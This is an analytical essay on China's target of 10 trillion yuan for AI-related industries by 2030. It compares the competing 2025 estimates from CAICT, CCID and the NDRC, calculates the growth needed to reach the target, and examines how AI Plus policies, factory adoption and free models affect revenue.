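Zheng may have been restating the 2017 goal, with its original meaning. The amount, the year and the phrase "related industries" all match. The 2017 plan runs until 2030, so the goal was still in force when he spoke, and officials take little risk in repeating a figure the State Council has already approved. Zheng's staff draft national plans, so they almost certainly knew about the goal.

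However, the reports of Zheng's remarks do not mention the 2017 plan. They connect the figure with AI Plus, and the State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025 sets no yuan goal for 2030 for either core or related industries. Zheng also gave no separate figure for the core industry, which the 2017 plan expected to drive growth in related industries, and his total could well include it. If he was using the 2017 definition, he would probably have mentioned the target of 5 trillion yuan by 2025, since he spoke only two months after that deadline.

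Alternatively, the NDRC may have made a fresh estimate that happened to match. This would be less of a coincidence than it seems, because Chinese planners often use the figure of 10 trillion yuan, as Zheng's other figures of about that size show. CCID's forecast of 12.6 trillion yuan for 2030 shows that someone working with recent data could arrive at "more than 10 trillion" without looking at the 2017 plan. But it is hard to believe that nobody at the NDRC noticed the match.

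The truth probably lies between the two explanations, with the NDRC keeping a familiar number because it still looked reachable and letting its meaning shift towards the newer, looser idea of a smart economy. This is a guess, and the NDRC could disprove it by publishing what it counts. If it is right, we can learn little from the figure about how the AI boom has changed official expectations, because the State Council chose 10 trillion yuan five years before ChatGPT appeared, and the NDRC did not raise it after the core industry reached its own 2030 goal five years early.

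## Measuring 2025 output and the growth required

The NDRC has not published a starting figure for its 10 trillion yuan target, but officials and government institutes have given three totals for 2025 that could serve as one: over 1 trillion yuan, over 1.2 trillion and 4.77 trillion. To reach 10 trillion in 2030, the industries would have to grow by about 58 per cent a year from the lowest total or about 16 per cent a year from the highest.

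### Three totals for one year

Only the lowest figure comes from the NDRC. In Zhu and Zhang's account of the July briefing, Wang Ruomeng said the amount had "exceeded a trillion" (*chao wanyi*) and mentioned no institute, method or list of industries. The phrase is loose enough to fit both 1.05 trillion and 1.27 trillion.

If Wang meant the core industry, as seems likely, the 1 trillion yuan figure is MIIT's 1.2 trillion yuan rounded down. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) likewise uses 1 trillion in its headline but cites CAICT's estimate of more than 1.2 trillion for the same industry and year. The 1 trillion yuan is therefore better read as a minimum than as a competing estimate, and the growth rate calculated from it as a maximum.

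CAICT's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025 began as a forecast. In January 2026 CAICT put the core industry at over 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 per cent, and expected it to pass 1.2 trillion in 2025. China Daily reported that Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at MIIT, repeated the expectation at a press conference. By March, MIIT's minister was stating it as a result, and in August CAICT published a fuller estimate with growth of 40 per cent. The headline figure has been "over 1.2 trillion" since December 2025, before the year had ended. The forecast may have been very accurate, or the wording may have been loose enough to fit almost any final count.

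CAICT's three layers added up to 907.9 billion yuan in 2024, so growth of 40 per cent would bring the 2025 total to 1.27 trillion, somewhat above the rounded figure of 1.2 trillion. Some charts of CAICT's series show growth of only 33 per cent for the same year, presumably because they divide 1.2 trillion by a 2024 total rounded to 900 billion.

Officials were still using the figure at a conference in Beijing at the start of December 2026, where they described the core industry as "currently" worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, with more than 6,600 companies, according to Wang, Sun and Du. The company count dates from June 2026, but the yuan figure is for 2025. A reader who mistook it for a 2026 total would count only four years of growth to 2030 and conclude that the industry had to grow by 70 per cent a year.

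CCID's 4.77 trillion yuan, by contrast, is a weighted revenue total for the smart economy. Gao, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), from the institute's smart-economy research group, explain the method in *智能经济的“五维”架构体系与核心产业规模*. They used the national classification of industries, the statistics bureau's classification of the digital economy and MIIT's reports on digital industries to pick 91 industry categories, in 12 fields, that make smart products or provide smart technology services. They then rated each field's "intelligence" on a five-step scale from low to high and used the ratings to weight revenue.

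Under CCID's weighting, a field with a low rating contributes only part of its sales, so the size of the total cannot be explained by counting every smart device at full price. CCID also leaves out firms that merely use AI. Gao and colleagues treat the use of AI in particular settings as part of the smart industries, but outside the core. Even with both restrictions, CCID's total is about four times CAICT's, so its 91 categories must include a lot of business that CAICT does not count.

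The total can also grow if CCID raises a field's rating, even when sales stay the same. Suppose a field has sales of 1 trillion yuan and a "medium" rating that counts half of them, so that it contributes 500 billion. If CCID later raises the rating and counts 70 per cent, the contribution rises to 700 billion. These percentages are invented, because Gao and colleagues do not publish theirs. They also do not say whether the ratings stayed the same between 2023, when they put the total at 2.0 trillion yuan, and 2025, so higher ratings could account for some of the growth between those years.

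A comparison with CAICT's figures gives a hint of this. Working back from CAICT's growth rates gives a core industry of about 730 billion yuan in 2023. CCID's total was about 2.7 times as large that year and about 3.8 times as large in 2025. Over those two years, CCID's total grew by 54 per cent a year and CAICT's by 32 per cent. Smart products may have spread faster than the core industry grew, as phone and computer makers added AI features to goods they already sold. Rising ratings would also increase the ratio, and we can't separate the two effects using the published totals.

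Smart products brought in 3.19 trillion of the 4.77 trillion yuan, and technology services brought in the other 1.58 trillion. Gao and colleagues describe the smart economy as still in the first of three stages, in which AI does single jobs such as checking parts for defects or answering customers' calls. In the second stage, it would help run whole business processes, and in the third, autonomous agents would be the basic units of economic activity. They write that most of the value in 2025 still came from traditional rule-based algorithms, and that products based on tokens and agents had yet to contribute much. Much of the 4.77 trillion yuan probably came from equipment and software that firms would have sold even without the recent advances in language models.

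| Source of the figure | What it covers | 2025 total (yuan) | Growth | Method |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Wang Ruomeng, NDRC | AI-related industries | over 1 trillion | over 30% forecast for 2026 | none given |
| CAICT, used by MIIT | core AI industry | over 1.2 trillion | 40% in 2025 | the institute's estimate for three layers |
| CCID | smart-economy core industries | 4.77 trillion | 54% a year from 2023 to 2025 | revenue of 91 industry categories, weighted by intelligence |

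### Where the 40 per cent came from

CAICT's August estimate splits the core industry into its three layers. The shares and growth rates below are those in 中国网's *中国信通院：2025年中国人工智能产业规模超1.2万亿元 同比增40%* (2026).

| Layer | Share of 2025 total | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applications | 55% | 22% |
| Infrastructure | 38% | 59% |
| Models and frameworks | 7% | 189% |

The three growth rates look too far apart to produce 40 per cent, and their simple average is 90. They have to be weighted by the size of each layer in 2024, before the growth happened. An easy way to do this is to set the whole industry in 2025 at 100 and divide each share by its growth factor, which gives the layer's size a year earlier:

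- applications: 55 ÷ 1.22 = 45.1
- infrastructure: 38 ÷ 1.59 = 23.9
- models and frameworks: 7 ÷ 2.89 = 2.4

These add up to 71.4. An industry that grew from 71.4 to 100 grew by 40 per cent:

100 ÷ 71.4 ≈ 1.40

The sizes calculated for 2024 also agree with the figures CAICT published the year before. Applications make up 63 per cent of the total by this calculation and 62 per cent in the earlier figures, and the other two layers match as closely. This makes the 40 per cent slightly more credible, because a change in what CAICT counted between the two years would probably have caused a mismatch. The agreement does not verify the amounts themselves, because both sets of figures come from CAICT.

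Infrastructure supplied about half of the increase, applications about a third, and models and frameworks about a sixth. Sales of models nearly tripled but started from almost nothing. Applications, the largest layer, grew most slowly. This matters for the target because applications are what households and ordinary businesses buy, and much of the infrastructure spending is a bet that they will buy more applications later.

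On the narrow count, applications made up 55 per cent of the industry's 1.27 trillion yuan in 2025. If they kept growing by 22 per cent a year, they would reach about 1.9 trillion yuan in 2030. Infrastructure and models would then have to supply the other 8.1 trillion, 14 times their 2025 revenue, which would require growth of 70 per cent a year. It would be unusual for suppliers of computing power and models to earn four times as much as suppliers of finished applications, because the users of applications ultimately pay for most of the computing power. For a narrowly defined industry to reach 10 trillion yuan, applications would almost certainly have to grow much faster than they did in 2025.

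Projecting the fastest-growing layer forward would be just as unwise. Models and frameworks grew by 189 per cent, a rate that markets reach only in their first years. If that continued, their output would rise from about 90 billion yuan in 2025 to 18 trillion in 2030, well above the 10 trillion target for all AI-related industries.

The mix of layers has a less obvious effect on the total. Because infrastructure and models were a larger part of the industry at the end of 2025 than at the start, the same three growth rates would produce more overall growth in the following year:

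0.55 × 22 + 0.38 × 59 + 0.07 × 189 ≈ 48 per cent

So overall growth would rise from 40 to 48 per cent in 2026 without any layer growing faster than before. Wang forecast growth of "over 30 per cent" for 2026. If that forecast covers the same industry and means a figure in the thirties, the NDRC expects at least one layer to slow down.

### The rate needed to reach 10 trillion

Between 2025 and 2030 there are five years of growth. If an industry grows by the same percentage each year, the rate it needs is:

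annual growth = (10 ÷ 2025 total in trillions of yuan)^(1/5) − 1

To grow from 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 to 10 trillion in 2030, the industry has to become 10 ÷ 1.2 = 8.33 times as large. The fifth root of 8.33 is about 1.53, so it has to grow by about 53 per cent a year for five years. The table gives the same calculation for the other two totals. It also shows what each total would reach by 2030 at 30 and 40 per cent a year, roughly the range of Wang's forecast for 2026 and CAICT's growth figure for 2025.

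| 2025 total (trillion yuan) | Multiple needed | Growth needed a year | In 2030 at 30% a year | In 2030 at 40% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 58% | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 | 8.3 | 53% | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 4.77 | 2.1 | 16% | 17.7 | 25.7 |

On the narrow count, the target requires much faster growth than CAICT has recently recorded. The core industry grew by 24 per cent in 2024 and 40 per cent in 2025, and growth does not seem to have exceeded 45 per cent in any year since 2021. If the industry kept growing at the 2025 rate, it would reach 6.5 trillion yuan in 2030, more than a third short of the target, and would first pass 10 trillion in 2032. At 30 per cent a year, it would pass 10 trillion in 2034.

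Starting from 1.27 trillion yuan instead of 1.2 trillion lowers the required annual growth rate only from 53 to 51 per cent, so the conclusion does not depend on CAICT's rounding.

On the broad count, the industries need to grow at less than a third of their recent rate. CCID's total rose by 2.77 trillion yuan between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.4 trillion a year. Getting from 4.77 trillion to 10 trillion takes another 5.23 trillion over five years, or a little over 1 trillion a year. The smart-economy industries could therefore add less each year than they have been adding and still meet the target. The core industry would have to add an average of about 1.8 trillion yuan a year, roughly five times what it added in 2025.

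This difference is also some evidence of what Zheng meant in March. If the 10 trillion yuan referred to the core industry, the NDRC's forecast implies that the industry would grow by a little over 30 per cent in 2026 and then need to grow by nearly 60 per cent in each of the following four years. A planning ministry could believe that, but it would normally explain why growth should nearly double as the industry gets larger. With a base near CCID's, the target requires no such acceleration, but Zheng and Wang would then have been using the same term for two different things.

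The NDRC could also have had a total between the two in mind. Turning the formula round gives the 2025 total from which a given growth rate would lead to 10 trillion yuan:

2025 total = 10 ÷ (1 + annual growth)^5

The industries Zheng had in mind could reach 10 trillion yuan by growing 40 per cent a year until 2030 if they earned at least about 1.9 trillion in 2025. At 30 per cent a year, they would need to have earned about 2.7 trillion.

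Local figures suggest that a total of this size is plausible. The totals from Zhejiang and the Shanghai Municipal Government add up to about as much as CAICT's national figure. The headline of *《北京数字经济发展报告（2025—2026）》发布 2025年人工智能核心产业规模约4500亿元*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, puts Beijing's core AI industry at about 450 billion yuan in 2025. Adding Beijing brings the combined total to 1.71 trillion yuan, excluding Guangdong, which has Shenzhen's electronics industry.

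From 1.71 trillion, the required growth is 42 per cent a year, and adding the other provinces would lower it further. The sum is not a reliable national total, because local definitions vary, a company with offices in two provinces could be counted twice, and local officials like to report a large AI industry. It does show that under a moderately generous definition, still much narrower than CCID's, the target could be reached at recent growth rates.

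The starting figure could also be higher than CCID's. Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026) gives official figures for the "data industry", which overlaps with AI. The industry earned 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, up 15.7 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of that, 4.99 trillion, came from data-related software, which includes AI applications, and data resources, which include services sold by the token. From a base of 6.78 trillion, growth of about 8 per cent a year, roughly half the 2025 rate, would reach 10 trillion in 2030. No official has suggested using the data industry to judge Zheng's target, and most of it is probably ordinary software. But some of its revenue could belong in a broad AI total, and a ministry could easily find a definition that made the target easy to meet.

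All of these growth rates are in current prices, and prices in parts of the AI industry fall quickly. Where they do, the amount sold has to grow faster than revenue. If the price of a unit of computing power fell by 30 per cent a year, for example, a supplier whose revenue had to grow by 53 per cent would need to sell more than twice as much each year:

1.53 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 2.19

At the 16 per cent growth required on the broad count, the same supplier would need to increase the amount sold by about 66 per cent a year. This may still be possible, because falling prices attract customers. However, the use of AI, measured in tokens or computing hours, can grow rapidly while revenue grows too slowly to meet the target.

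### Forecasts for 2030

CCID is the only government institute to have published a forecast directly comparable with Zheng's. Gao and colleagues expect the smart-economy core industries to grow from 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025 to 12.6 trillion in 2030 and 29.6 trillion in 2035. That is growth of 21 per cent a year to 2030, and an average of 20 per cent a year over the decade.

The forecast already assumes a sharp slowdown from 54 per cent growth. Even so, it ends 26 per cent above the target, and with steady growth the total would pass 10 trillion yuan in 2029, a year early. Growth could be another five percentage points lower than CCID forecasts before the target was in danger. There is reason for caution about this margin, since CCID belongs to one of the ministries promoting the industry and does not publish the weights behind its starting figure.

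CCID also gives the smart economy's share of a larger total, and this helps to show what its forecast involves. Ma describes the 12.6 trillion yuan as 25.1 per cent of "digital economy revenue". Gao and colleagues are more exact and call the larger total the combined business revenue of the digital industries, which means sales by firms such as electronics makers, telecoms operators and software companies. It is not the digital economy's contribution to GDP. Dividing each forecast by its share gives the size of the digital industries that CCID must have in mind:

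| Year | Smart-economy core (trillion yuan) | Share of digital-industry revenue | Implied digital-industry revenue | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 4.77 | 13.7% | 34.8 | 30.0 |
| 2030 | 12.6 | 25.1% | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| 2035 | 29.6 | 47.7% | 62.1 | 32.5 |

The implied 2030 total for the digital industries is about 50 trillion yuan, which would require them to grow by nearly 8 per cent a year. The part CCID does not count as smart would grow by less than 5 per cent a year, and the smart part would contribute about half of all new digital revenue.

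The remainder shrinks by some 5 trillion yuan in the five years after 2030. The forecast must therefore depend on smart products replacing ordinary ones on a large scale, or on CCID giving the same products higher weights. Some of this replacement presumably happens before 2030, as with AI phones and computers. It would account for part of the growth from 4.77 trillion to 12.6 trillion yuan, and would count towards a broadly defined target just as much as new spending would.

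Three commercial forecasts for China's AI market, collected by CCID's AI research group, all fall below the 53 per cent annual growth that the narrow count requires: 30.6 per cent from Market Research Future (for 2025 to 2035), 41.8 per cent from Statista (2025 to 2031) and 47.1 per cent from Grand View Research (2025 to 2030). If CAICT's core industry grew at these rates from 1.2 trillion yuan, it would reach 4.6, 6.9 and 8.3 trillion in 2030. This is only a rough test, because the research group does not explain what each company counts as the AI market, and their definitions may differ from CAICT's. Still, market research companies' forecasts tend to be generous, which makes it more significant that all three are below the required rate.

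The same research group cites another such company, Precedence Research, which puts the world AI market at 757.6 billion US dollars in 2025, or about 5.2 trillion yuan. CAICT's core industry would be a little under a quarter of that, which is plausible for China, but CCID's 4.77 trillion would be an implausible 90 per cent or more. Precedence must therefore define the AI market much more narrowly than CCID does, which is one more reason not to apply a commercial growth forecast to CCID's total. Zheng's 10 trillion yuan is nearly twice Precedence's 2025 figure for the whole world.

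Forecasts with a clear boundary cover much smaller markets. The market research firm IDC expects Chinese industrial companies to spend nearly 90 billion yuan on AI in 2028, after growth of 38 per cent a year. Two more years at that rate would bring their spending to about 170 billion yuan in 2030, or 1.7 per cent of the target, even though these companies are central to the government's plans for manufacturing. IDC's figure excludes their other effects on the industry, such as extra sales of the machines in which AI is installed.

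IDC is more optimistic about "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world. At its 2026 conferences in China, IDC forecast that Chinese spending on it would rise from 1.4 billion dollars to 77 billion within five years, growing 94 per cent a year. At that rate, spending would reach only about 38 billion dollars in five years and would take six to get near 77 billion, so IDC may be counting from an earlier year than its wording suggests. Taken at face value, the forecast is equivalent to about 530 billion yuan. Industrial AI and embodied intelligence together would then bring in some 700 billion yuan around 2030, or 7 per cent of the target, if the two forecasts do not overlap. Phones, vehicles, chips, cloud computing, software and other industries would have to supply the remaining 9.3 trillion.

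## Judging whether AI Plus can create the demand

Households, companies and public bodies would have to buy most of the goods and services counted toward the target. AI Plus is meant to get them to buy, and it can probably raise the use of AI quickly. Its effect on sales is harder to predict, because a factory or a phone owner can start using AI without paying an AI company anything.

### Six areas and two percentages

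The State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025 with a set of "opinions" (*yijian*), a type of document that sets a direction for ministries and local governments but leaves most of the details to them. It put the NDRC in charge of coordination, which helps explain why the NDRC's head announced a figure for 2030. The table lists the programme's six areas. The last column is an inference from the products involved.

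| Area | What the State Council wants | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | scientific models, faster research and development | research institutes, company laboratories |
| Industry | AI in factories, farms and services | businesses |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, home devices, digital assistants | households |
| Public welfare | AI tutors, help with diagnosis, care for the elderly | schools, hospitals, families |
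| Governance | city management, safety monitoring, official paperwork | central and local government |
| Global cooperation | open-source models, help for developing countries | foreign customers, or nobody |

The government can tell its own departments to buy AI and press state-owned firms to do the same, but households decide for themselves. Global cooperation might even cost Chinese firms some revenue, since the State Council wants them to share their technology as a public good.

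The opinions' two numerical goals are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council did not specify whether these are percentages of people, firms or devices in use. They are not sales goals, and the rate could rise without anyone buying anything if, for example, a phone maker adds an AI assistant to old phones through a free update.

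The goals also leave limited room for growth from new users. Going from 70 to 90 per cent in three years would raise the number of users by 29 per cent, or about 9 per cent a year if the population stays the same:

(90 ÷ 70)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent

The 10 trillion yuan target requires annual growth of 16 per cent on the broad count and 53 per cent on the narrow one. After 2027, existing users would therefore have to spend more each year, and on the narrow count their extra spending would have to account for nearly all of the growth.

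The State Council wants suppliers to develop "Model as a Service" and "Agent as a Service", which could turn AI use into regular income because customers typically pay by subscription or usage. It also calls for rules that tolerate failed trials, presumably so that managers of state-owned factories and hospitals can try AI products without risking their careers.

### The plan for factories

The plan for manufacturing is much more specific. MIIT and seven other government bodies drew it up in December 2025 and published it in January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets a 2027 deadline for all the main goals. Economic Daily's *放大“人工智能+制造”加速器作用* (2026) reports the progress made on two of them by October 2026.

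| Goal for 2027 | Number | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| General-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 | |
| Industrial AI agents | 1,000 | over 100 |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 | over 500 |
| Typical uses to spread among manufacturers | 500 | |
| Benchmark companies for others to copy | 1,000 | |

If both sets of figures use the same definitions, manufacturers and their partners have built five times as many datasets as planned but only about a tenth as many agents. This is plausible, because officials can commission a dataset, whereas an agent has to do useful work in a factory.

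None of the goals is set in yuan, and suppliers could meet the goal for agents by giving agents away. But MIIT does order an estimate of the AI industry's size and a set of indicators for monitoring how AI is used. It also encourages local governments to hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what a company pays for computing power or a model. Vouchers can raise measured sales directly. If a factory buys 100,000 yuan of computing time and pays 30,000 of it with a voucher, the supplier records a sale of 100,000 yuan.

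### Pilot bases and model factories

China's more than 30 national pilot bases deal with an earlier stage, when a product works in the laboratory but no customer trusts it yet. Their Chinese name, *zhongshi jidi*, refers to the trials between laboratory work and full production. Each base serves one industry or field and provides data, computing power, models and places to test them, so that firms don't each have to arrange their own.

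Zhejiang Daily's *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026) describes the six bases in Zhejiang. Reporters heard about a robotics start-up whose machine never missed an object in the laboratory but often failed to grasp one on a production line. At the base for robots, engineers vary the light and the position of objects to expose such failures before customers see them. At the medical base, nearly 300 senior doctors from 64 specialties design tests for diagnostic software. The base also runs an online catalogue from which hospitals and developers can request models, datasets and cloud servers.

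Zhejiang has over 300,000 small cultural and tourist organisations, and hardly any could develop AI themselves. The tourism base offers them ready-made components to combine, such as digital guides and customer-service programs. This should bring in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. But the bases may lower spending per user while they increase the number of users. If ten firms share one dataset, nine of them no longer pay someone to build their own.

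The pilot-testing bases for AI applications are still new. Xu and Pan, in *抓好AI应用中试基地建设* (2026), find that many have similar functions, that it is unclear how they will earn money, and that their links with industry are too weak. They advise regions with little industry to use a neighbour's base instead of building a full set of facilities. If the bases cannot find paying customers for their services, the products they test may also struggle to sell.

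State-owned firms also help by opening more than 1,000 uses of AI to outside suppliers. A mine or a power company describes a job it wants done and lets suppliers try to do it on site, which can give a young AI firm its first large customer. People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026) reports more than 1,000 uses already built in 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicine, though these may not be the same ones. A thousand contracts at an assumed 10 million yuan each would come to only 10 billion yuan, or 0.1 per cent of the target, so the policy can matter to the total only if many other firms copy the results.

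Smart factories are the best place to look for such copying. By October 2026 China had over 56,000 at the basic level, 9,000 at the advanced level and 500 at the "excellence" level above it, according to 第一财经's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026). At factories at the top, "pilot" level, AI is part of more than 70 per cent of business activities, as Huang and Zhang report in *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026). But most basic-level factories have much less AI, and according to Economic Daily's article, many earlier projects produced showcase workshops that looked good but were hard to copy.

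### Why one adoption rate is 80 per cent and another is 30

Officials give very different figures for how widely industry uses AI. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) quotes an NDRC figure of more than 80 per cent for the "overall penetration rate" in key industries. MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said in July that just over 30 per cent of manufacturers above China's statistical threshold of 20 million yuan in annual revenue were using AI, according to 第一财经's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026).

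MIIT's figure is easier to interpret because it is a share of firms. The NDRC does not seem to have published a list of its key industries or a definition of penetration. Both figures could be correct, because the NDRC's may cover banking, telecoms and online services, which adopted AI earlier than most factories did, and may give large firms more weight. For example, if three of ten manufacturers use AI and those three make 80 per cent of the group's sales, the adoption rate is 30 per cent when firms count equally and 80 per cent when they are weighted by sales.

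Two further rates come from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, another institute attached to MIIT. 马 and 汪 (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, report that the adoption rate of AI in the "key scenarios" of manufacturing was 34.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. These scenarios are presumably important tasks such as design, scheduling and inspection. Only 10.6 per cent of larger manufacturers were using large models to change how they did business. Most industrial AI is therefore probably older and narrower, such as programs that recognise faults in images or predict when a machine will break down.

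For judging the 10 trillion yuan target, the key-scenario rate is the most useful of the four, because it comes with a rate of change. It rose by 5.5 percentage points from the year before, when it must have been 28.7 per cent. Another four years at that pace would bring it to about 56 per cent in 2030, almost twice the 2025 level:

(28.7 + 5 × 5.5) ÷ 28.7 ≈ 1.96

On the broad count, the industries have to become 2.1 times as large by 2030. If demand everywhere grew as fast as the use of AI in factories, they could nearly reach that size with no rise in spending per use. On the narrow count, they have to become 8.3 times as large, so with the same growth in use, spending per use would have to more than quadruple. This comparison is rough because factories are only some of the customers.

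The NDRC's rate would give a less encouraging forecast. If AI has already reached 80 per cent of key industries, few new customers remain there, and growth has to come from selling more to existing ones.

### An inspection system from trial to contract

Visual quality inspection is one of the most common industrial uses of AI. A camera photographs each product on the line, and a model trained on pictures of defects identifies the ones to reject. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes a new air-conditioner plant in Guangzhou where the electronics company TCL combines visual checks under special lighting with infrared sensors that find refrigerant leaks. The plant has 32,000 sensors, 106 cabinets of servers and more than 2,000 AI agents. TCL invested nearly 2 billion yuan in this phase of the site, but that sum includes ordinary factory costs, and the share spent on AI is unknown.

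A smaller manufacturer would usually start by looking for a supplier, and local governments try to make this easier. In Guangzhou's Huangpu district, officials collect problems from makers of car electronics and machinery, publish them as a list and invite AI firms to propose solutions, according to Economic Daily's *推动人工智能在先进制造业应用* (2026). Chongqing goes further by giving each major project its own team of officials. Large carmakers there, such as Changan and Seres, open their production to smaller firms developing visual inspection and other systems.

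MIIT sets out the technical steps in an appendix to its plan. The factory first checks how digital its equipment is and chooses a problem worth solving. It installs sensors and a small computer near the line, then collects pictures and labels the defects in them. Engineers take a model already trained on general images and adjust it with the factory's own pictures, a process called fine-tuning. They measure how many defects the model misses and how often it rejects a good product. After a trial on the working line, the factory puts the system into regular use and reviews it from time to time.

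The table gives invented but plausible prices for such a system. The narrow count covers CAICT's core industry, and the broad count is a total like CCID's.

| Item | Yuan | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Cameras and lighting | 600,000 | probably not | at least in part |
| Computer beside the line | 300,000 | yes | yes |
| Labelling of pictures | 100,000 | yes | yes |
| Software and fine-tuning | 500,000 | yes | yes |
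| First year of support | 100,000 | yes | yes |
| Time of the factory's own engineers | 400,000 | no | no |

The factory spends a total of 2 million yuan. This adds 1 million to AI sales on the narrow count and up to 1.6 million on the broad one, before any double counting between the supplier and its hardware vendors. The factory's savings from fewer defects do not count as AI sales, although they are the reason for buying the system. An unpaid trial would also add nothing to sales, even if the factory reported in a survey that it was using AI.

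Cheng and Zha, researchers at the Jiangsu Academy of Social Sciences, write in *推动人工智能与制造业深度融合 塑造发展新优势* (2026) that many manufacturers would rather do the work themselves. If the factory's own staff label the pictures, fine-tune a free model and look after the system, sales fall by 700,000 yuan, to 300,000 yuan on the narrow count and 900,000 on the broad one. The adoption rate is the same whether the factory does this work itself or buys it.

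The outside supplier earns only the 100,000 yuan for support in the second year, so it needs new customers every year to keep its revenue from falling. China has roughly half a million industrial firms above the size threshold. If all of them bought a system like this in 2030, sales would come to about 800 billion yuan, or 8 per cent of the target, and most of that would not recur in 2031. Factories could make a large contribution to the target only by adopting many kinds of AI and continuing to pay for them.

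### What holds factories back

Yang Chao, a researcher at the Development Research Center, the State Council's think tank, thinks better models alone would not remove the main obstacles. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang said that cost, varied production settings, and strict requirements for data and reliability make it hard to use AI in factories on a large scale. This view is more sober than one might expect from a government researcher, and the evidence from the pilot bases supports it.

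The data problem arises partly because a factory that makes few faulty parts has few pictures of faults for training an inspection model. Cheng and Zha add that training data for industrial models are scarce and expensive to label, and that older industries use many kinds of machine with incompatible data formats. According to Economic Daily's October article, 92 per cent of larger industrial firms have undertaken digital upgrades, but only 63 per cent of production equipment is digital, and the rest produces no data for a model to use.

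Reliability affects how much labour AI saves, as well as safety. One line at the TCL plant completes an air conditioner every seven seconds, which would be about 12,300 a day if it never stopped. Suppose, using invented rates rather than TCL's, that one unit in a thousand is faulty and that an inspection model wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones. The model would then reject about 123 good units a day and at most 12 faulty ones. Workers would have to recheck all of them, and ten out of every eleven would be fine, so a model with 99 per cent accuracy might save this factory very little labour.

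A mistake in a chemical plant could cause an explosion. The head of Zhejiang's petrochemical base told Zhejiang Daily that companies there want to use AI but do not dare to do so lightly. The base tests models in real production settings and keeps a person in charge of the final step. That makes the models safer to use, but the plant still pays the operator, so it saves less and will presumably pay less for the software.

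Varied settings make the supplier's work expensive. A model trained to find scratches on glass is little use for checking welds, and even two glass factories may have different cameras and lighting. If each new customer needs weeks of fine-tuning, the supplier's costs rise almost as fast as its sales. The supplier resembles an engineering consultancy more than a software company, which can sell another copy at almost no cost. With the 1,000 agents and 500 typical uses in its plan, MIIT is trying to make more of the work reusable.

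Cost is the biggest obstacle for small firms. Economic Daily describes some of them as afraid to make the change, unsure how to, or unable to afford it. Vouchers help with affordability, and pilot bases help with the fear and lack of know-how. A workshop that could never spend 2 million yuan on an inspection system can still afford a subscription at, say, 800 yuan a month. But if AI spreads among small firms mainly through products at such prices, suppliers will need a great many customers to earn much revenue. A million firms paying 800 yuan a month would bring in 9.6 billion yuan a year, about 0.1 per cent of the target.

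### Free models and cheap tokens

Many leading Chinese developers release the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and run them. Wang Weiming said that downloads of open-source models had passed 10 billion worldwide. That is good evidence that the models are popular, but poor evidence of revenue, because a download normally earns the developer nothing and a single engineer or automated program can make hundreds.

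Use inside China is also very high. People's Daily puts the number of people using generative AI at over 700 million by the middle of 2026, more than half the population, and daily use at hundreds of trillions of tokens. For these users to bring in 1 trillion yuan a year, a tenth of the target, each would have to pay about 1,430 yuan, or 119 yuan a month. That is a lot to charge when the main chatbots have free versions.

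Tokens give a similar result. Take daily use as 300 trillion tokens and assume an average price of 1 yuan per million. If users paid for every token, the revenue would be:

300 million yuan a day × 365 ≈ 110 billion yuan a year

This is 1.1 per cent of the target, and actual revenue is probably lower because companies also use tokens to run free services. At a constant price, use would have to grow about ninefold for tokens to bring in 1 trillion yuan. If prices fell by 30 per cent a year for four years, it would have to grow about 38-fold. Token use has been growing fast enough to make even that conceivable, but token sales would still make up only a tenth of the target.

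The usual reply is that free models create sales elsewhere. Someone who downloads a model still needs a computer to run it on, and a cheaper model makes it worthwhile to put AI into more machines. People's Daily gives two examples. A computing centre in Wuxi filled all 2,000 of its AI processors within three months of opening and has more than 20 customers. Horizon Robotics has shipped over 15 million driver-assistance processors, which are now in more than 8 million cars. Sales of AI phones and computers are also part of this demand.

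If a free model lowered the price of the inspection system's software and fine-tuning from 500,000 to 200,000 yuan, revenue per system would fall from 1.6 million yuan to 1.3 million on the broad count. Suppliers would then need 23 per cent more customers to keep total revenue the same. On the narrow count, revenue per system would fall from 1 million yuan to 700,000, and they would need 43 per cent more. Cheaper software could plausibly attract that many extra buyers, so free models are less of a threat to the target than they first appear, particularly on the broad count, where more of the money comes from hardware.

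Free models do not stop developers from earning money. Revenue in CAICT's "models and frameworks" category nearly tripled in 2025, when free Chinese models were already widely available. Large customers often pay for support, security and reliable access even when they could run the same model themselves.

But many AI devices replace ordinary ones, so hardware sales are not all new demand. The processors also bring in little money. At an assumed 500 yuan each, Horizon's 15 million processors would bring in 7.5 billion yuan over several years. The cars that contain them cost hundreds of times as much, but car sales would count toward the target only if the NDRC includes whole vehicles.

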